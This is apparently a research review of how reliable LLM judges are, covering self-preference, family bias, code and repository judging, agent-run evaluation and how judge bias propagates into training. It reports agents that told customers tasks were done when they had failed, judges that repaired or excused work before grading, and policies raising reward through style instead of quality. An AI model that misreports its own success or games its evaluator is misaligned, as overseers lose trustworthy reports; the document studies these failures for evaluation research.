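A judge may give its own outputs higher marks than other models' outputs simply because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that judge A prefers its own answer to model B's as

P(A picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better A's answer actually is, b is A's bias towards its own work, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts δ + b into a probability. An unbiased judge (b = 0) whose answer is better by δ = 1 picks its own answer 73% of the time, and so does a biased judge (b = 1) whose answer is no better than the other (δ = 0).

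To measure self-preference, Chen, Wang and colleagues took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate that a panel of three other models gave the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, undervalued them. A comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have suggested slight self-preference by Qwen, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

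This correction still makes poor judges look biased. By this measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct favoured its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct favoured its own by 2.1. But a judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If the panel prefers that model's answers only 5% of the time, the measured bias is 45 points even though the judge has no preference.

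### A baseline of equally wrong answers

The baseline that Roytburg and colleagues proposed corrects for guessing by swapping the judge's losing answer (one that is wrong or worse than a rival's) for another model's. Self-preference is the difference in how likely the judge is to vote for each:

self-preference = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

A judge that guesses has a probability of 50% in both cases, so its self-preference is zero.

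Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons. The judges included Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4 models, and the tasks were mostly short, such as maths problems, small programs and news summaries. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries.

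The preference that remained was often larger in larger models. The table shows the Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

| Judge | Probability of voting for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |

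Chen, Wang and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their method counted small models' guessing as bias. The figures for the largest models are less certain, since the 72B model got only 50 questions wrong.

A large model's mistakes may also be more convincing than a small model's, so any judge would vote for them more often. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by limiting the replacement answers to those from models of similar accuracy, and separately to those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but noisier. A more direct check would be to show the same wrong answers to an unrelated judge.

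### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the judges' writing from the experiment. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each element was a one-sentence description of something such as an event or a character. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing which model had made them. Each selection was probably a few hundred tokens long. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

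Some of the raw gaps were large. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 points for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own selections lower than others', by 0.67 and 0.90 points respectively. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so quality explained much of its gap.

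Chae and colleagues then fitted a model that allowed for how harsh each judge was and how good each selection was. With all ten judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar marks. A judge that marks this way can appear to favour its own work only because it doesn't mark that work down when the other judges do.

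The average effect was near zero, but some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, it differed by about half a point from one judge to another. The experiment cannot detect a preference that depends on wording, because the judges had not written any of the sentences.

Telling a judge who had made a selection did affect its scores. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored similarly, then showed it each one labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Six judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro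 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

The effect was smaller on research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Developers could unintentionally create such a label by asking a model to grade its work in the conversation where it did the work.

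### The same answer before different judges

Other studies give the same answers to different judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of answers to 194 everyday prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the experiment measured family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models related to it.

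The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available votes, 7.6 points more than the 42.1% they got from the other three judges. The Yi judge's votes alone don't show this excess, because it gave the other families' answers a similar share, 50.1% on average. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, which was 16 points more than it gave the other families' answers. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's excess was also 7.6 points. The excess was 8.4 points for the Gemma judge and 3.4 points for the Llama judge.

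Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts on some of the pairs. Controlling for these verdicts did not reduce the family preference, so differences in quality probably do not explain it. But the two human graders whose verdicts they used agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, and the judges were all older open models.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in newer judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from its own model with its average rank from the other seven:

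rank bias = average rank from other judges − rank from own model

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The paper's averages imply that it placed its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but this could hardly have been larger because the other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0 on average.

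Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in quality between answers, but it does not establish which judge is right. A model that misjudges a drug as safe will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. The outside judges will rank it lower, and the difference will look like self-preference. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so some of the bias they measured may come from such errors. In other cases, the model that wrote the answer may have been right and the outside judges wrong.

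Studies that vary the answer but not the judge have the reverse problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired short answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about equally. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4% for a designated answer when both came from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias. These results could appear without any self-preference if most judges like LongCat's style and dislike Claude's. Comparing each judge with other judges, as Awuni and colleagues did, would test this.

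### Self-preference when the criteria are objective

Rubrics might be expected to prevent self-preference, because each criterion leaves the judge less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. Some were instructions such as using no commas, and others were tests that a piece of code had to pass. The researchers took the criteria that an output had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

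ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / error rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

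The ratio of 20 probably overstates GPT-5's self-preference. A strong model mostly fails on hard problems, while weaker models also fail on easy ones, where mistakes are easier to spot. GPT-5 may have overlooked its own failures because they were harder to detect. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but this ratio doesn't control for it, because it compares all of GPT-5's failures with all of the other models' failures.

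On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges from different model families did. Among the open models tested on following instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they used a rubric. Rubrics therefore seem to reduce self-preference but not eliminate it.

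### What the explanations predict for longer text

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing and favour it for that reason. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Longer text contains more clues to its author. If each 100 tokens doubled the odds that the judge wrote the text, 1,000 tokens would multiply those odds by about a thousand, and further text could hardly make the judge more certain. Self-preference should therefore rise with length and then level off, perhaps well before the length of a research report. If recognition affects scores as an explicit label does, the 0.43-point label effect roughly indicates the most that recognition could add.

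In Ansari and colleagues' study, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when every answer was labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Chae and colleagues' result seems to differ, possibly because they used a different label. "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while a product name does so only if the judge knows which model it is. Ansari and colleagues found most of the bias without any names, and they suggest that style or shared conventions may explain it better than explicit recognition.

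The other proposed cause is familiarity, meaning that a judge favours wording it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. Awuni and colleagues found that the average log-probability judges gave each token was −0.69 for answers from their own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable to the judge when a related model had written it. Controlling for this difference reduced the family-preference coefficient by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

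More direct evidence comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. The measured self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Some of the original figure was probably due to guessing, but a figure due only to guessing should not have fallen so much if the rewriting preserved the answers' relative quality.

If familiarity causes self-preference, the bias may not grow with length. The gap of 0.69 per token adds up to 69 over 100 tokens and 6,900 over 10,000, but a judge that responds to the average gap should be no more biased on a long report. The average gap could also shrink, because a judge that has read many pages by another model may find that model's style easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured only the first 400 characters of each answer, roughly 100 tokens, which is too little text to test this.

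Ansari and colleagues tested directly whether length affects this bias. The eight models each held 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked the same consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.17). They also checked whether a model favoured its own work more when that work was longer than usual. Doubling the number of tokens went with a bias 0.54 places smaller on the doctors' questions, but 0.24 to 0.33 places larger on the consultations.

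Pombal and colleagues, by contrast, report in an appendix that self-preference grew with output length on HealthBench and on code. Longer outputs often answer harder questions, so the judge's uncertainty could again explain the increase. Both benchmarks consist of single answers or small programs. A search found no test of self-preference on research reports or whole codebases, so it is conjecture that self-preference keeps growing at those lengths.

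### When the judge and the policy are related

Developers often train a policy with a judge from the same family, sometimes with a copy of the policy itself. A judge that adds the same bonus to everything its family writes does little harm in GRPO, which compares each attempt with others by the same policy. If three attempts deserve 6, 7 and 8 and the judge adds one point to each, the scores become 7, 8 and 9. Each attempt's distance from the average stays the same, so the training signal does not change.

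The bonus matters more in rejection sampling. If developers keep every output that scores at least 8, an extra point lets through outputs that deserve only 7. If they use the judge to choose among outputs from several models, it will also select too many from its own family.

A judge's preference for familiar text can also distort GRPO, because attempts worded more like the judge's own writing get a larger bonus. The policy can then raise its reward by changing its style without improving the work. A policy from the judge's family probably starts with much of that style already, so it may have less to gain this way than an unrelated policy.

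Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose a policy's work contains 100 faults, 30 of which come from a mistaken belief about how a programming library behaves. An unrelated judge that catches 80% of the faults misses 20. A judge that shares the belief but catches 80% of the other 70 faults misses 14 of those and all 30 of the shared ones, or 44 in total. Asking the same judge again will not help. As training removes the faults that the judge penalises, the shared ones will make up a growing proportion of the remainder.

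GPT-5 may have overlooked its own coding failures because it favoured its own work or because those failures were hard to spot. The difference matters less for training, because either way the judge would reward a policy based on the same model for the mistakes that policy is most likely to make. The judge's 97% accuracy across all models' code would largely hide this problem, so developers need to measure its accuracy on the policy's own failures.

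Using judges from several families reduces self-preference, and researchers also use such panels to detect exploitation during training. In Pombal and colleagues' test on instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most judges share, and models from different companies may share some mistakes because they learned from similar text.

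## How judges fare on codebases and long agent runs

Judges are easier to check on code because researchers can run the code and compare a judge's verdict with test results instead of expert opinion. Tests are imperfect because they can miss faults or require details that nobody asked for, but a program cannot pass them by looking well written.

### Faulty functions that judges pass

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. The same models had written most of the functions, and people had written the rest. Each prompt contained a description of what the function should do and the code itself, which was probably a few hundred tokens at most, but no tests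 or correct solution.

The researchers first checked the benchmark's tests. They discarded 59 of its 460 problems because the official solution failed the tests, and 27 because an empty or dummy function passed them.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the Java functions that failed the tests, along with 72% of those that passed. If half of a policy's Java attempts were correct, only 59% of the attempts this judge accepted would be correct. In Python, it accepted 35% of the functions that failed and 46% of those that passed. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 79% of the faulty Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

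Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of each judge's errors by hand. In 37% of the faulty functions that judges had passed, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the judge lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The judges did about as badly on functions that used no outside code, so missing context does not explain most of the problem. When judges rejected correct functions, the most common reason (33%) was that they criticised statements not in the code or called a requirement missing when the code met it.

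In another test, the researchers took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted and used a program to plant a bug in each. Each model rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, but GPT-4-turbo caught only half of the faulty Java functions that models had written. A small random edit often looks out of place, whereas a model's own mistake usually looks like reasonable code. The 332 functions were probably also easier to judge, since both models had already judged them correctly. Recall on planted bugs can therefore greatly overstate the share of real bugs a judge would catch.

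Some of those rejections may not have come from detecting an error. The researchers also rewrote the same functions without changing what they did, such as by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted the originals.

The judges were also harsh on code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed the tests. It rejected 28% of all Java functions that passed, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct ones written by models. The preference for model-written code therefore seems real, much like the low ranks that judges gave human literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*. Crupi and colleagues instead contrast the 47% with the judges' tendency to overrate model-written code, which is a less fair comparison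 because a judge cannot overrate a correct function. Self-preference was weaker. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code slightly more than other models' code, and the other reliable judges showed no such tendency.

### Misleading cues and correct code that judges reject

A judge's verdict on code can also depend on cues in the prompt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between two pieces of code, then repeated the comparison with a cue added to the prompt. The twelve cues included appeals to authority, the name of the model that wrote an answer, and a claim that one answer was a refined version. The judges were two open Qwen models and a GPT model, and the tasks were writing code, repairing code and writing tests.

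The judges' choices shifted towards the answer that a cue favoured, so their accuracy rose when that answer was right and fell when it was wrong. The largest change for the GPT judge came from a distracting cue, which lowered its accuracy on test writing from 77.46% to 62.51%.

Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time without a cue, 95% of the time when a cue favours the right answer and 65% when it favours the wrong one. If the cue favours right and wrong answers equally often, average accuracy is still 80%. Developers could easily add such a cue by accident, for instance by labelling an agent's second attempt "revised version".

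A policy in training writes the code being judged, but not the judge's instructions. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard cite an earlier study in which redundant code swayed judges without changing what the program did.

Judges also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3.1 with three prompts. The first called for only a verdict on whether the code met the requirement, the second for a verdict and an explanation, and the third for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version of any code the judge rejected.

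The judges often rejected correct solutions, and they made more mistakes with the more detailed prompts. This is surprising, because asking a model to explain its reasoning usually helps. But these prompts asked for the verdict first, so a written explanation could not inform it. The third prompt also asked for further work only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code contained a fault. Asking for the reasoning first might have had a different effect.

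Jin and Chen propose checking a judge's objection by running the original code and the judge's corrected version through the same tests. If the original passes them all, the objection was probably mistaken. This works for short functions, but a judge that objects to the design of a whole project usually cannot supply a corrected project to test.

### A judge for whole repositories

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tested an agentic judge on 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark that asks agents to build a complete software project, or repository, from a written specification. Each task had up to four candidate repositories, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

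The judge turned the specification into a checklist of N requirements, inspected the repository and returned two scores. The first was the checklist pass rate:

S(pass) = number of requirements met / N

The second, S(eval), was the judge's overall rating of the repository, which the team included because some requirements matter more than others. To check the judge, they ran each repository through the test suite of the project the task was based on, which gave a test score, S(UT).

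Their main measure was best-of-N accuracy. For each task, the judge selects the candidate with the highest S(eval), and the selection is correct if that candidate also has the highest test score. Guessing among four candidates would be correct 25% of the time. The team also measured regret, which is how much worse the selected candidate is than the best one:

regret = highest S(UT) among the candidates − S(UT) of the selected candidate

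Suppose four repositories have test scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Selecting the second or the last is an error, with a regret of 0.1 for the second and 0.7 for the last.

The team chose candidates whose test scores differed widely, so the candidates were probably easier to tell apart than several attempts by one policy in training. The tests also only approximate correctness, so a judge that disagrees with one may be right. In separate work on smaller coding tasks, the same team found test suites that checked something unrelated to the request or required a spelling mistake in the output.

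### How the repository judge failed

The team developed the judge's prompt using the model Qwen-Plus. The original prompt told the judge to write a checklist, review the code against each requirement, and report its scores. The judge often read the code without running it, or wrote a few tests too simple to expose real bugs, so it passed code that looked plausible but did not work. The team wrote version 1 of the prompt to make the judge test the code.

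The judge then tested individual functions but not the whole program. A repository could score highly even if it was broken as a whole, for example because two dependencies conflicted. Version 2 added an instruction to check that the program worked from end to end.

Version 3 addressed three further problems with the judge. It sometimes repaired the code before grading it, which hid the original fault. It sometimes ran tests already in the repository, which the agent under evaluation could have written, instead of writing its own. It also excused failed tests by arguing that the program's different behaviour was acceptable.

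The judge also read large parts of the codebase when it needed only the entry points and interface definitions. This used up its context window and made it worse at focusing on the relevant code. Version 4 included an instruction to read more selectively. Version 5 added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules.

| Prompt | Main change | Best-of-N accuracy | Mean regret | Tau |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
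| Version 1 | Run tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| Version 2 | Check the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| Version 3 | Do not repair or excuse the work | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| Version 4 | Read less code | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| Version 5 | Add many detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

The Qwen team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help a judge, while too many overwhelm it. Tau rose steadily from version 1 to version 4, which supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because version 5 lowered best-of-N accuracy by 7.8 points but left tau almost unchanged. With about 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves best-of-N accuracy by around 5 points.

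A later comparison in the same paper also suggests that this measure is noisy. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 62.6% with version 4. The paper gives the same reference for this model and Qwen-Plus, so they may be the same model. If they are, repeating the test removed half of the apparent gain from version 1 to version 4.

Version 4 selected the best repository more often than version 1, but its average regret was slightly higher, so its mistakes must have been worse on average. Dividing average regret by the error rate gives an average loss per wrong selection of 0.27 for version 4 and 0.20 for version 1. Version 4 would be the better choice for finding the single best repository, but it would offer little benefit to a developer who mainly wants to avoid bad ones.

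The team prefers the overall rating to the checklist pass rate because, it says, the rating is much more strongly correlated with test scores. Its results do not consistently support this. The checklist had the higher correlation under versions 1 to 3, such as 0.623 against 0.525 for the rating under version 2. The rating was slightly ahead under versions 4 and 5. It is therefore unclear whether a judge should form an overall impression of a repository or just count the requirements it meets.

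### Which model made the best repository judge

The team then used version 4 to compare four judge models.

| Judge | Best-of-N accuracy | Mean regret | Tau |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 |

Claude Opus 4.7's tau of 0.579 means it ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, if it gave no tied scores. It was also the most consistent judge across repeated tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus was nearly as accurate in some runs, but its results varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A developer who tried it only once could easily misjudge its accuracy.

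Even the best judge gave high ratings to repositories that failed many tests. The prompt defined 8 out of 10 or higher as acceptable work overall. The 139 repositories that Claude Opus 4.7 rated 8 or higher had an average test score of 0.615, and the 30 with the highest rating averaged 0.721. Some of this gap may come from tests that checked for details missing from the specification. But if the tests are roughly right, the judge accepted a lot of faulty work.

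A judge that ranks candidates badly can still be useful as a filter. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much worse than Qwen 3.7 Plus at choosing the best candidate, but the repositories it rated at least 8 had a slightly higher average test score (0.611 against 0.595). This matters for rejection sampling, which the Qwen team also tried with its judge's ratings, because a filter has to keep good work but doesn't have to rank it.

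These results show how well judges assess large outputs, but not whether judges get worse as outputs grow. To find out, researchers would have to group repositories by size while keeping the differences in test scores similar across groups.

The results suggest that models can still judge code when it is long. GPT-4-turbo could barely separate correct functions from faulty ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 was fairly good at ranking whole projects. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the advantages of a newer model that can run the code can evidently outweigh a large increase in length.

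### Step-by-step verdicts on long agent runs

Judges also have to assess what an agent did, not only the files it produced. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The benchmark has 305 tasks, with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

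The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest. Each received the record of a complete run, including screenshots, in one request. The input averaged 144,566 tokens per task, about 14 times the length of a typical research report in Chen and colleagues' collection. The researchers also tried Claude, Gemini and open models, but those requests failed because of limits on file size, image count or the context window.

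For the step labels, the researchers used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table gives results at the highest reasoning setting. The human row compares two people who labelled the same run independently.

| Judge | Subgoal identified | Feasible | Progress | Step completes subgoal | Final status of subgoal correct |
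|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% |

The judges were nearly as good as people at deciding whether the agent had completed a subgoal. The macro-F1 for completion somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers scored this label only where the judge had got the earlier labels right. In the final column, which does not have this problem, Sol was only 1.5 points below the human figure. Sol's estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for people.

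Judges were much worse at recognising progress and infeasible subgoals. People also agreed with each other less on these labels, but still far more than the judges agreed with people. If an agent searches several menus without finding an option, for example, the judge has to decide whether the option is missing or the agent has not looked in the right place. People labelled 15.3% of cases as infeasible. Sol labelled 9.7% as infeasible without reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting, so more reasoning moved it further from the human rate.

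This difference would matter if developers rewarded each step instead of the final result. A judge can be right that an agent finished seven of nine subgoals and still be wrong about which steps helped. Step rewards from that judge would sometimes encourage useless actions.

The strong results on completion are some of the best evidence that a judge can work with very long input. But the setting was favourable, because the judge had a list of specific subgoals and the screenshots needed to check most of them. Domhan and Zhu's judges got similar help from prompts about one sentence at a time. The averages also combine runs of different lengths, so we cannot tell whether the judges were less accurate on longer runs.

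### Agents that wrongly report success

The record of an agent's run usually includes the agent's own account of what it did. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a judge accepts that account when the task has failed. The study used τ-bench, which simulates conversations between a customer-service agent and a customer. A program compares the final database with the correct one to determine whether the agent succeeded. The judge saw the conversation, the agent's actions and their results, but not the program's verdict.

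In one run, the booking system returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In a third, it said a certificate was available immediately, although it had never verified the order. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed all three runs, with scores of 0.85 to 0.90 out of 1.

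Quinn and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by improving the rubric. They gave a model examples that the judge had scored wrongly, along with the true outcomes, and asked it to revise the rubric. After several rounds, they kept the version whose scores best matched the outcomes of a separate set of runs. Its criteria included whether the agent had fulfilled the request and whether its tools had returned errors.

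Of 52 failed runs in the final test, the judge passed nine with the general rubric and six with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, although the researchers describe it as about half as many, and it consists entirely of the three runs above. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs. With the general rubric, it passed 20% of the successes and 17% of the failures, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

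The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had also served as the agent, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current large judges. The three examples are more useful because they show a specific mistake that developers can test for, in which the judge accepted the agent's statement even though the record contained evidence of failure. A better rubric helped a little, but hardly at all on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs, compared with 23 before.

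*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs in which agents used Android phone apps, and tested six judging methods on them with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between two and four people labelled each run as a success or failure, agreeing 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the judge the agent's actions and a sample of screenshots matched or beat most of the more elaborate ones.

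Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5-mini, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of five judging methods, and 30 of these were successful runs that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failed runs that the judges had passed.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was relying too much on the last screenshot. An agent could complete a task and then leave the relevant screen, so the last screenshot no longer showed the result. The Qwen judges often accepted partly finished work or ignored a condition in the request, such as choosing the nearest car park. Both models sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking that the answer was correct.

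Giving a judge the agent's written reasoning does not necessarily make the judge less accurate. With three screenshots per run, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged at 83.8%. The reasoning may help a judge identify what the agent was trying to do. But these figures don't separate wrongly passed runs from wrongly rejected ones, so the reasoning could also have led the judges to pass some failed runs.

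Showing the judge more of the run did not always help either. On a fixed budget, a few clear screenshots were more useful than many at lower resolution. At about equal cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3%. The researchers had to reduce the image resolution to keep the cost equal, so the loss may come from blurred text rather than the number of images.

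### Whether judges give more credit to longer runs

A judge might pass a long run because the agent appears to have done a lot of work. To measure this preference, researchers have to compare long and short runs with the same true outcome. Comparing all runs could mislead them, because an agent that gets stuck may keep trying until it runs out of steps. Long runs would then fail more often, and even an unbiased judge would pass fewer of them.

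In Quinn and colleagues' results, the judge using the general rubric wrongly passed 5 of the 18 failures among the shortest third of runs, 4 of 17 in the middle third and none of the 17 in the longest third. With the new rubric, it also wrongly passed none in the longest third. The pattern in this small comparison is the opposite of a preference for longer runs.

This does not show that long runs are easier to judge. A long failed run may contain many error messages that make the failure obvious, or the judge may have been biased against long runs and rejected the successful ones too. The test had only ten successes, eight of which the judge rejected, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

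An agent can learn wasteful habits even if its judge doesn't prefer long runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but also took more than 50 steps unrelated to any of them. A judge that only counts completed subgoals would give this run full marks, and so would a test of the final result. To discourage the extra steps, developers would have to count them or ask the judge about them separately. In one of the methods that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested, the judge answers separate questions about whether the agent repeated itself and whether it chose its actions well.

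## What happens to a model trained on a biased judge

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on comparing attempts, so the policy improves only to the extent that better attempts at the same task get higher scores. It can also learn anything else that raises a score.

### Quality, bias and luck

Suppose that a judge's score S for an attempt is the sum of three independent quantities:

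S = Q + B + E

Here Q is the attempt's quality, B is the judge's bias for or against it, and E is random error that changes each time the judge scores the same attempt. If the judge adds the same amount to the score of every attempt at a task, that amount cancels when the attempts are compared, so B can mislead training only if it differs between attempts.

If developers average k judgments of each attempt, the correlation between score and quality is

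σQ / √(σQ² + σB² + σE²/k)

where each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how much that quantity varies among attempts at one task. Take standard deviations of 1 for quality, 1 for bias and 2 for random error. With one judgment per attempt, the correlation is 0.41. Averaging 16 judgments raises it to 0.67, but no amount of averaging can raise it above 0.71, because the bias is the same in every judgment.

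Now suppose that a developer keeps the highest-scoring of four attempts, and that quality, bias and luck each follow a bell curve. With one judgment per attempt, the chosen attempt scores 2.5 points above average, of which 0.42 is quality, 0.42 is bias and 1.68 is luck. With 16 judgments per attempt, the chosen attempt is 0.69 points above average in both quality and bias. With a perfect judge, it would be 1.03 points above average in quality. Averaging the judgments therefore strengthens selection for bias exactly as much as selection for quality. The policy can learn the features of the text that the judge overrates, but it cannot learn the luck, because the luck is not in the text.

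Longer work weakens this signal only if it makes bias or random error vary more relative to quality. If the standard deviations of quality, bias and random error all double, the correlation stays at 0.41. If only the standard deviation of the bias doubles, the limit on the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

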